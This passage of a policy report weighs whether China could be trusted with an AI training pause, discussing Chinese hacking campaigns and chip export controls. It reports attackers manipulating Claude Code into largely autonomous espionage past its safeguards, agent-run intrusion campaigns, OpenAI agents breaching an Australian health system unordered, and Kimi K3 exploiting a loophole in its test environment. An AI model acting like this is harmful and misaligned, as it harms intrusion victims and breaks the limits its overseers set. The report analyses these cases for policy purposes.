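Outsiders could also see much more of the hacking than they would of a secret training run. The victims had records on their own computers, and a private company could investigate and publish its findings without either government's permission. A laboratory that breaks a pause doesn't have to touch anyone else's network, so other countries would need technical checks to catch it. Outsiders can test an open-weight model once it is published, but by then the training is over. Responsibility for a training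 run would be easier to establish, though, because Xi could plausibly say that he didn't control every hacker in China but could hardly say the same about a company running thousands of advanced chips for months.

A pause would require a far greater sacrifice than the 2015 promise did. China could resume stealing trade secrets at any time, but a laboratory that stops training may never make up the lost time. The United States would have to stop too, which would make the terms fairer but harder to win support for in Washington. Both governments would also need to detect cheating much faster. The APT10 charges came more than three years after Xi's promise. Leading Chinese laboratories are only about four to eight months behind American ones, so China could overtake the United States if it broke a pause and nobody noticed for a year.

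## State hacking and the argument that it makes Chinese restraint implausible

Much of the Chinese hacking that worries Washington today falls outside the agreement Xi made with Obama in 2015, so it doesn't break Xi's promise. Some American analysts and politicians still see the hacking as proof that a Chinese promise to slow down on AI would be worthless.

### Three campaigns

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese hacking group that shows little interest in stealing secrets. In February 2024 three American agencies, including CISA, and partners in Australia, Canada, Britain and New Zealand issued a joint warning about it, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The group had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations on the American mainland and in US territories, including Guam, a Pacific island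 with large American military bases. In some networks it had kept access for at least five years.

The agencies treat the group's link to the Chinese state as a fact. They have "high confidence" that its purpose is pre-positioning, which means gaining hidden access to infrastructure to disrupt it later in a crisis or war. They infer this mainly from the choice of targets, since a water company has little information that would justify five years of effort, and from the hackers' habit of renewing their access without taking much else. The agencies warned about what the group could do in the future but didn't accuse it of having shut anything down.

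Salt Typhoon is closer to ordinary spying, on an unusually large scale. In August 2025 agencies from 13 countries, including the NSA, published *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), about hackers who had been breaking into telecoms, government, transport, hotel and military networks since at least 2021. The agencies think the stolen data lets Chinese intelligence follow its targets' communications and movements around the world. They link the hacking to three named Chinese companies, which they say serve units of the army and the Ministry of State Security. They are more careful about the label, because the activity they describe only partly overlaps with what security companies call Salt Typhoon. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that the intrusions may have exposed the phone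 data of nearly every American.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reports that hackers manipulated the company's programming tool, Claude Code, into attacking about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attacks succeeded in a small number of cases. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack, and the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the rest. Anthropic has "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Underhill's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) identifies the group as GTG-1002.

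This report met more doubt than the government advisories did. Security researchers complained that Anthropic hadn't published the technical traces others would need to look for the same hackers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that people were using such scares to regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic admitted that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a stolen secret, so it is hard to know how much of its work was useful. A day after publishing, the company also corrected its figure for the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

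Anthropic had an interest in publicizing the attack, because the story promotes the power of its model and supports its case for restrictions on China. But it also had to admit that hackers had got past its safeguards. The attack probably happened much as Anthropic describes, though the public must rely mostly on the company's word for how independently Claude worked and who directed the attack.

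### The attacks of October 2026

Newer cases have made the doubts about GTG-1002 matter less. On 21 October 2026 Microsoft said a Chinese-linked group it calls Storm-0940 had broken into the IT services company ConnectWise with ARTEX, a freely available security-testing tool that an AI model can run. CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* reports that the group targeted hundreds of organisations in fields including defence, energy, law and the media. Most of the attempts failed, but the group quickly gained high-level access at many organisations. ConnectWise's chief executive, Manny Rivelo, said the evidence his company had reviewed also pointed to a group aligned with the Chinese state, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Says Chinese Hackers Used AI Tool To Breach ConnectWise*.

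Eight days later the security company CrowdStrike described a separate campaign that used the same tool. A group it calls Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms providers and American defence and semiconductor companies. The AI agents ran mostly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and a person gave them instructions in Chinese when there was a decision to make.

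Reported victim counts range from nine to about 140. CrowdStrike confirmed what the hackers did once they were inside nine organisations. The larger number, in The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), also includes organisations where the company has only moderate confidence that the hackers got in. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a person at a keyboard typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, whereas the agents could exceed 1,500. CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda a "China-nexus" group, a looser term than "state-sponsored", but the group's interest in foreign ministries' mailboxes suggests a state link, since few criminals would have much use for them.

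### The argument in five sentences

China carries out large covert operations in other countries' networks and denies them when caught. AI makes these operations more valuable. A state that benefits from secret advantages will cheat on any limit it can evade, so a Chinese promise to hold back on AI is worth little.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make this case most bluntly in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, writing that China favours arms control on AI partly because "Beijing intends to cheat". They argue that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They use GTG-1002 as an example and point out that China had presented itself as the architect of global AI governance only months earlier. According to a note at the end, Claude largely wrote the part of the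 article with that example, based on one author's conversation with it. This doesn't weaken the argument, but Anthropic's own report is a better source for the facts.

Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China under Biden, reaches a similar conclusion, mostly on other grounds. He wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* in May 2026 that an agreement "would be impossible to verify" and that China is "unlikely to abide by it". He calls current AI models the most powerful hacking weapons anyone has built, but he bases his doubts about Chinese promises more on Beijing's record in arms control and on the theft of American AI technology. Senator Richard Blumenthal also told Semafor that he doubted Beijing's trustworthiness, although his colleague James Lankford supported a dialogue.

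*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market Washington think tank, makes a general argument that would apply to any rival: when cheating is hard to detect, an agreement gives an advantage to any party that cheats, because those that comply are still restrained. R Street therefore supports talks, a hotline and voluntary norms, but nothing that would limit American companies.

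### What hacking says about promises

The evidence for large covert operations is strong. Investigations by several governments support the attribution of Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon to China, and independent private companies keep finding new Chinese campaigns. China publicly denies such hacking. After the ConnectWise attack, a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington said that China "opposes and fights hacking activities in accordance with the law". Beijing may be less categorical in private. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a closed meeting in Geneva had made ambiguous remarks about the infrastructure hacking, which the Americans present took as an admission and a warning over Taiwan.

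Governments rarely admit to spying, so a false denial doesn't mean that a state would break a treaty. But it would make an AI agreement harder to trust. Most arms agreements begin with each side declaring what it has, and an AI agreement would probably begin with lists of data centres and planned training runs. Washington would have little reason to trust such a list without checking it when it comes from a government that routinely denies what 13 countries say they have seen.

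Beijing could make the same argument about Washington. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of a long hacking campaign against the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps China's official time. Banks, power grids and communications networks need accurate time, so if the accusation is true, the operation could have enabled disruption as well as spying. The ministry is not a neutral source, and American agencies seldom confirm or deny such claims. But nobody seriously disputes that the United States hacks Chinese networks, and CSIS notes that remarks at the May 2026 summit seemed to equate the two countries' conduct.

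Dodge and Hochberg would answer that American law makes the difference, and they have a point about private companies. If Congress limited AI training, an American laboratory that broke the law would have to fear prosecutors, journalists and its own employees, while a Chinese laboratory with the Party's blessing would not. But Chinese planners would worry about a secret American government project, which would be much better protected from all of these.

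Spying also didn't violate the 2015 deal, which allowed it. That same year, a group of UN experts that included Chinese and Americans agreed that states shouldn't intentionally damage each other's critical infrastructure. That norm is voluntary, and unused hidden access doesn't clearly violate it, though it shows that Beijing reads such agreements narrowly. Vapor Panda's move into drug and chip companies is more awkward for China, because some of that hacking may be the commercial theft that Xi promised to end. Whether he kept that promise is better evidence about Chinese promises than spying he never promised to stop. He seems to have partly kept it for a few years.

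The sceptics also disagree about what Beijing wants. Dodge and Hochberg think it has "a strong preference" for arms control on AI, because it could sign and then cheat. McGuire thinks it is extremely suspicious of arms control and will avoid any real limit. McGuire's view fits the record better. If Chinese leaders thought they could break promises without consequence, they would have had good reason to welcome Amodei's proposal in September and go on training in secret. Instead they rejected it, as they have rejected limits on their nuclear arsenal. A government that bargains this hard before signing presumably expects that it might have to comply, or that it would suffer if caught cheating.

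### What a pause would cost the hackers

The claim that AI makes hacking more valuable is well supported, and it counts against a pause more directly than general distrust does. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, found that hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*. A government that stops improving its models therefore gives up intelligence and military advantages as well as commercial ones. Those asked to accept the loss would include the Ministry of State Security and the army, which the Salt Typhoon advisory names as customers of the companies involved.

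The UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack gives some idea of the gap between Chinese and American models. Kimi K3 got only about halfway through on average, while the best American models nearly finished. The later steps probably matter most to an intelligence service, because a hacker who stalls halfway may have seen part of a network without controlling it. A pause at these levels would leave Chinese agencies with that handicap for as long as they relied on domestic models.

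ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites an estimate by the American think tank IAPS that China will have a model on a par with Anthropic's Mythos by February 2027. On that estimate, a pause that began at the end of 2026 would stop Chinese laboratories a few months before they reached that level.

The United States would also fall behind if it paused alone. McGuire says AI models double in capability every four months, and Anthropic said in late 2025 that models' cyber skills had doubled in six months. If either pace continued, a rival that kept developing AI would be four to eight times as capable after a year, in both defence and attack.

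Still, the test scores may exaggerate how much a pause would hinder China's hackers in the short run. TeamT5 says the hackers prefer DeepSeek's models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and have weak safeguards. It had yet to record an attack with Kimi K3, which it thinks is too expensive for them. In October, experienced people using a middling model got into many organisations. DeepSeek's models are already public, so a pause on training wouldn't take them away, and the hackers could keep finding better ways to use them.

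How much China would lose by pausing also depends heavily on whether the United States pauses. If American companies kept building better models and used them to repair their software, Chinese hackers would lose access to networks they can enter today. If both countries paused, American defences would improve more slowly, and China would mainly give up its chance to catch up. China would therefore lose much less from a mutual pause than from pausing alone, but only if it could be confident that the Americans had stopped.

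### Rivals who spied on each other and kept agreements

The argument is weakest where it moves from secret advantage to cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union spied on each other throughout the Cold War and still limited their missiles. RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) concedes that Beijing can't be trusted but argues that the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks "didn’t require trust", only a shared belief that having no agreement would be worse than having an imperfect one. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* notes that the two governments worked together on satellite monitoring, inspections and exchanges of missile data.

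R Street's strong counterexample is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed before secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. The convention provided for no inspections, and the work needed only laboratories that looked much like legitimate ones. R Street's other example, the 1922 treaty that limited battleships, is a weaker example of hidden cheating because Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934. It illustrates a different danger, that a country could keep to a limit on AI while gathering chips, then leave the agreement and advance quickly.

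The Soviets also cheated on agreements with better checks, but with less success. In 1983 American satellites spotted a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defences didn't allow one. Moscow denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down. Dodge and Hochberg are right that the Soviet record of compliance was poor. But the radar was the size of a stadium, and spying exposed it. American hacking of Chinese networks could similarly make it riskier for Beijing to train a forbidden model in secret.

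Whether a state would cheat on AI therefore depends a good deal on what the agreement limits. Volt Typhoon could stay hidden for five years because an intrusion takes a few people and leaves little behind. A frontier training run, by contrast, is a large industrial project. If a modern AI chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run as large as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 would need about 21,000 chips for three months, plus power, cooling and engineers. Few Chinese data centres have that many advanced chips, and foreign governments already try to track the chips.

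This advantage shrinks quickly for smaller runs. By the same arithmetic, a run the size of Kimi K2.5's needs fewer than 2,000 chips for three months, which would be easy to hide among China's many ordinary data centres. Even at a large site, an outside observer can't tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. R Street makes this objection, arguing that nobody can tell a compliant research programme from one that breaks the rules. Dodge and Hochberg add that one model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with "no inspectable change in inventory". Their example is about using a finished model, so it is a better argument against a ban on certain uses than against a limit on large training runs.

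McGuire's proposal is also hard to reconcile with his claim that no agreement could be verified. He wants the United States to widen its lead first, and expects that China would then be far more likely to comply because it would "fear detection and reprisal" by a country with better AI. If better American AI could detect cheating, verification is difficult rather than impossible, and Chinese compliance depends on how likely China is to be caught.

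Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, sets the same standard without requiring an American lead. Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks an agreement can work if cheating is easy enough to detect and the penalties are severe enough to deter it. The US response to Chinese hacking so far gives little reason to expect that the second condition would be met. According to CSIS, the Trump administration paused plans to sanction China over Salt Typhoon in December 2025 because officials feared endangering a trade deal. China had been caught but faced little punishment. Beijing would know that a government unwilling to give up a trade deal over the phone data of most Americans might not give one up over a secret training run either.

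The argument shows that a Chinese promise on AI isn't enough by itself, and Beijing can reasonably say the same about an American one. It doesn't rule out an agreement with good checks and credible penalties, because its premise about cheating applies only to limits that a state can evade. People who reject every agreement have to show that checks can't work, which they can't do by citing a record of spying.

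### Common exposure to criminals and stray agents

Hacking also gives the two governments a reason to cooperate, since both have networks to protect. Anyone can download the Chinese models that state hackers use, including criminals willing to rob Chinese banks. Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne says in Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations* that China's open models are "running well beyond anyone’s oversight", which should worry Beijing as much as Washington. Even McGuire accepts that a model in the hands of terrorists could be catastrophic for both countries. Kyle Chan of Brookings finds in *China is scared of AI* (Chan 2026) that China has begun to pay special attention to two large-scale AI dangers, one of which is cybersecurity.

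Agents that act without orders are a more recent problem. According to Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health system in June 2026, but the company discovered this only in August and told Canberra in September. Chinese systems have shown smaller signs of the same behaviour. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that an American company, Frontier Security, found that Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its closed test environment during a hacking test.

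State hacking makes such accidents harder to explain, even with an incident channel. After Volt Typhoon, an American power company that found a stray Chinese agent in its network would naturally assume that China had put it there deliberately. Beijing's explanation would sound like its usual denials, even if this time it was true. Denying everything therefore damages China's credibility, which would hurt it most in a crisis, when it badly needed Washington to believe it.

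Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, argues in Townhall (2026) that a threat to both countries can support cooperation "even when there is no trust". He accepts that Chinese companies cheat and steal chips, and he wants tighter export controls. But he says a dangerous agent from a Chinese company endangers China too, and that many of the officials he met understood this. He would limit cooperation to the few risks that cross borders and compete without restraint on everything else.

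Those risks push the two governments towards controlling who gets powerful models more than towards training them more slowly. Each would like to have the best hacking model for its own agencies and keep it from criminals, terrorists and the other government. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos was a step towards such control, and Beijing could impose similar limits when a Chinese laboratory builds an equivalent. None of this would require a pause, but the security agencies would have a reason to want one if they lost control of their own tools. A hacking agent that picks its own targets could expose an operation that took years to prepare, or start a conflict nobody in Beijing had ordered.

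## Chip export controls as a bargaining issue

The United States tries to keep China from getting the strongest AI by banning sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China or requiring a licence for them. Easing these controls is probably the most valuable thing it could offer China in exchange for a limit on AI. It has eased some of them since 2025 in exchange for a trade truce and revenue, without asking for any restraint on AI.

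### What the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, says its rules of October 2022 and October 2023 restrict China's ability to buy and make advanced computing chips. A ban on chip sales alone would have left Chinese companies free to buy chipmaking machines and produce the chips at home.

In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside a processor and feed it data. A fast processor with slow memory is often left waiting for data, so this restriction mainly hurts Chinese companies that design their own AI chips. The same rule covered more chipmaking equipment and software, and it applied American law to more goods made outside the United States, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The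 US government claims authority over these goods because their makers use American technology, and this lets it stop a South Korean company from shipping memory to China.

BIS can loosen the controls without rewriting its list of goods. Exporters apply for licences, and the agency can tell its staff to judge each application on its merits instead of presuming that the answer is no. This change is easy to make during a negotiation and just as easy to reverse.

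### The H20, the minerals and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, so that it could keep selling to China after the 2023 rules. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for it, which in practice ended the sales. Three months later the administration let them resume.

China also restricted exports of its own. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for that month's chip rule, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Makers of semiconductors, satellites and military equipment use these materials. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium but only 36 percent of mined antimony, so its threat to withhold gallium is much stronger. In October 2025 Beijing announced separate controls on rare earths. These export controls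 helped make Washington back down in that year's trade war.

Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea at the end of that month. The United States lowered tariffs, and China paused its new rare-earth controls and suspended the ban on the other minerals until 27 November 2026. The United States also suspended for a year an export control that had extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. The Trump administration had therefore already shown that it would give up such a control in a deal, at least temporarily.

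In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, the Rubin family, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. BIS began reviewing applications case by case in January. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and the US government charged a 25 percent tariff when they passed through the country. Neither government announced any Chinese commitment on AI in return.

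### Computing power for rent

Until November 2026, the controls mostly applied to the hardware itself. A Chinese company couldn't import Nvidia's best chips, but it could rent time on them in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. On 16 November, BIS released a rule targeting this practice.

A supplier now needs a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will give a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This unit combines a chip's peak speed with the length of the numbers it works on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation by the news site TechCrunch that the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

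That leaves room for experiments but hardly any for frontier training. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 chips would need about seven months to complete a training run as large as Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, and about seven years for one as large as GPT-5's.

Splitting the work between sites does little to avoid the rule, because BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres and counts access through middlemen. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already installed abroad if the operator starts using them for Chinese customers on this scale. If a data centre operator won't identify its customers, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Commercial recommender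 systems, which pick products and posts for users of online shops and social media, are exempt.

BIS also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that they will end up in China. Most American-owned data centres there can still receive chips without a licence. The same rule makes it harder for unapproved chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers after the rule came out.

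BIS will consider applications for the data-centre licences case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Operators that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence. Trump could therefore ease the pressure on China considerably by enforcing the rules leniently, without repealing any of them.

### The bargaining of November and December

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It followed the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over an undisclosed relationship with a woman the US government is investigating for possible links to Chinese intelligence. Both events helped officials and lawmakers who wanted tighter controls, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. BIS says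 the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also leads the American side of the AI dialogue.

China responded to the rule on 17 November. The foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and contrary to understandings between the two sides, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry, which can retaliate, said China would take countermeasures if Washington insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), but named no measure or deadline. It also complained that the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, which in this context meant the trade truce. In the reported statement, the ministry didn't threaten to leave the AI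 dialogue.

The Chinese account of the summit two days later covered AI safety but not chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi came closest to the subject when he said that disagreements the two sides couldn't resolve immediately "should be managed constructively". The two men may have discussed chips in private, but the omission shows that Beijing didn't want a public quarrel over them, probably because Trump was the American most likely to soften the rule. Alicia Garcia Herrero of the bank Natixis said that "Trump is Xi's best option" for stopping a spiral of new controls, according to a syndicated report carried by NDTV.

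Beijing could then have retaliated by letting its suspension of the minerals ban expire on 27 November, which would have restored the ban automatically. Instead, the commerce ministry extended the suspension on 24 November, but only for two months, whereas the previous suspension lasted a year. The separate ban on sales to American military users stays in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" if Washington's next move on chips goes further.

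The ministry announced the extension hours after Trump helped Huang, a strong supporter of selling chips to China, get his job back. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thinks the early announcement may have been a signal to Trump. Zhao denies that China was rewarding Huang's return, and nobody has produced evidence of a link. Beijing had enough other reasons to wait, since Xi faces a party congress in 2027 and a rare-earth ban would have ended a truce that also benefits China.

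Relations have been less friendly since the end of November. On 30 November, China's commerce ministry announced export controls on some advanced robots. *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times, 2026) described the controls as tit-for-tat for American restrictions in July. Hours after the announcement, three American departments warned companies about the risks of doing business in China. Washington had also announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods, a level China had already accepted, and said it might double the tariff if trade talks collapsed, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*.

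The timing of the robot controls suggests that China could act on the threat of 17 November months later, which is a reason not to treat two or three quiet weeks after the chip rule as acceptance. On 30 July the commerce ministry promised to "resolutely retaliate" over an American import ban on new Chinese robots, according to Arab News' *China threatens retaliation over US import ban on robots, power inverters* (2026). It restricted robot exports four months later, citing national security. That may not have been retaliation, since Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University sees the measure as part of a longer Chinese effort to control technologies in which its companies are strong. CNA's *China imposes export controls on certain robots, Unitree shares plunge* reports that China is also expected to restrict exports of some AI products soon.

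| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14–15 December 2026 | Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami |
| 29 December 2026 | China's robot export controls take effect |
| 10 January 2027 | The trade truce and the pause on rare-earth controls expire |
| 27 January 2027 | The suspension of China's gallium, germanium and antimony ban expires |
| 17 February 2027 | The 90 days for data centres already serving Chinese companies run out |

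On this schedule, Beijing must decide about the truce and the minerals before it knows how strictly Washington will enforce the rule on existing customers. The obvious answer would be another short extension. Both governments could keep agreeing to extensions for some time, each holding its strongest measure in reserve and hoping the other stays short of minerals or chips.

### What the controls are for

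Dario Amodei thinks the controls create the lead that would make it safe for democracies to slow down. He rejects Jensen Huang's claim that sales would keep China dependent on American technology. In a January post quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), he wrote that China will build its own chip industry "one way or another". He expects this to take many years and thinks selling China chips in the meantime only helps it.

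Amodei wants three to five years to widen the American lead and negotiate from strength, but some supporters of the chip controls expect them to hold for less time than that. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation that also opposes selling China more high-end chips, quotes an estimate that the United States has 24 to 36 months before Chinese AI is no longer short of compute. If that is roughly right, China's shortage would end at about the time Amodei would like serious bargaining to start, and lifting the controls would by then matter much less to Beijing. This is only one estimate, and China could have enough chips for its own needs while still having far fewer than the United States.

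Another possibility is to offer China easier access to chips in exchange for limits on AI that outsiders can verify. Peter Salib's proposal to bargain with trade pressure is the closest to this. Harding opposes any agreement that weakens the chip controls, and he doubts that guardrails nobody can verify or enforce would constrain China. Verification would address part of his objection, but China could still take the chips, keep to the limits for a year and then stop. That risk is the most serious objection to any such trade.

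Chinese officials and state media argue that the controls reveal the real purpose of American talk about safety. Global Times made this argument about Amodei in September, and on 1 December the commerce ministry said the curbs on remote computing were aimed at suppressing China's AI development. But Xi asked Trump to work with him on AI safety on the day the rule took effect in November, so he evidently doesn't think the controls make every such conversation a trap. Still, he was only asking for talks, which required little of him. The suspicion would matter more if Washington proposed a cap on training, because a Chinese laboratory that promised not to use chips would be in much the same position as one that can't get them.

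The American government has kept export controls out of the AI talks, as Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said in September 2026. This lets officials set up an incident channel without first settling a four-year dispute. Zhao says Beijing did something similar in November, when it kept the dispute over AI chips from affecting the truce. But the two subjects probably can't stay separate in a negotiation about pacing. The easiest limit to measure would be on the compute used in a training run, and it would make little sense to discuss how much compute China may use without also discussing how much it may buy.

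These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different stages. Greer's separation suits the current talks, while a trade becomes possible only if both governments want to limit development. But Amodei and the supporters of a trade do disagree, because he wants the controls to last as long as the danger does.

### What easier access would be worth to Beijing

H200 licences look like a weak offer today. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China and planned no more shipments. It gave no reason. American officials had described H200 sales to China as minimal in July, but Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products there for the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 H200s if it included nothing else, enough to do nearly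 four training runs of GPT-5's estimated size at once over three months.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and several large internet companies have received about 10,000 H200s each, according to the Reuters text in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong in November because Beijing hadn't let them into the mainland. This number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, since those chips would cost about $18 billion at the assumed price of $30,000 each. Most of them may still belong to Nvidia or its distributors. Whoever owns them, Beijing could have let in a large number of American chips this year and chose not to, so it is unlikely to accept a limit on AI in return for permission to buy more of them.

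Access to data centres abroad is worth much more. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had forecast that rented overseas capacity would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7 percent. If Washington closed both routes completely, China would lose about 40 percent of the total, and its other sources would have to grow by two-thirds to replace it. The actual loss would be smaller, because no rule works perfectly. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

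Nvidia's revenue gives another rough measure. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cost the company $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre sales next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At the pace of the last reported quarter, licensed sales to China would have brought in less than $10 billion a year. Some of the lost sales would be to data centres with few Chinese customers, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. Nvidia expects no loss of revenue because other buyers are waiting for the same chips, but that would not help China, since the chips would go to those buyers instead.

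Leaks of restricted chips to China reduce the value of any US concession on export controls. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Huang admitted under questioning in Congress at the start of December that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. A recent study found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. Beijing won't concede much in return for access that its companies already have illegally. Better enforcement would therefore strengthen Washington's bargaining position, even if it planned to relax the rules later.

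China's own production is the hardest part to judge. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, told Congress that the Chinese company Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The H200s in Hong Kong numbered three times that, and each is probably better than what Huawei was making then. But Kessler's figure is old, and he had a policy to defend. If output grows as fast as the estimate Harding quotes implies, a concession that would matter a great deal to Beijing in early 2027 could be nearly worthless by 2029. Amodei sees the remaining time as a chance to build a lead, but it also gives anyone who wants to trade away the controls in a deal with China a reason to do so soon.

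### Why Beijing refuses chips and protests against the ban

Beijing condemns Washington for restricting exports of some chips, but it restricts imports of the H200, which Washington allows, to protect Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Every H200 that Alibaba buys is an order that a Chinese chipmaker doesn't get, and these companies need large orders to improve their products. American controls had shielded these companies from that competition. When Washington relaxed the controls, Beijing had to restrict imports itself to keep protecting them.

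The other worry is dependence, which is the basis of Huang's case for selling to China. Louis-Vincent Gave of the financial firm Gavekal compared the approach to drug dealing, in which the seller gains power over addicted customers, according to The Korea Times. These arguments are public, and Chinese officials also watched Washington block the H20 and then allow it within about three months. They therefore have good reason to expect that a future president could cut off supplies once Chinese data centres depended on them. The same fear has affected aircraft purchases. Harding reports that the Boeing deal agreed in May ran into trouble in July because China wanted assurance that Washington couldn't later restrict support for the planes, though a Chinese airline did order 50 of them in November.

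China's protests against American chip export controls make sense even though China also limits imports of those chips. Beijing wants to decide for itself how many American chips to let in, and an American ban takes that decision away. Beijing can relax its own import limits in a week if Huawei falls behind, but only Washington can lift an export ban. Protesting also has no downside for China and supports its case to other countries that the United States uses technology as a weapon.

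Unlike the old ban on sales, the November rule cut off Chinese laboratories' access to rented computing power. This form of access suited Beijing best because laboratories could train large models without filling China's data centres with Nvidia chips, which left domestic chipmakers most of their protected market. That probably explains why the ministries reacted more sharply to this rule than to Nvidia's decision, announced the next day, to stop shipping the H200.

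Chinese internet companies want more compute now, while ministries that care about self-sufficiency want them to wait. The imports of about 10,000 chips per company look like a compromise between the two. An American offer of chips would help the companies make their case, but the ministries would suspect a trap.

### Chips stay, and promises can be withdrawn

Suppose the United States shipped 100,000 advanced chips to China in return for a two-year limit on training. If China abandoned the limit after six months, a quarter of the agreed period, it would still have all the chips, which would keep working for years. The United States could stop further deliveries but couldn't recall the chips it had already shipped.

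Sales of chipmaking equipment are harder to reverse, because one machine can produce chips for many years, though its maker could refuse to supply parts and service. High-bandwidth memory is built into Chinese processors as soon as it arrives, and is then hard to recover. A careful US negotiator would therefore offer equipment and memory last.

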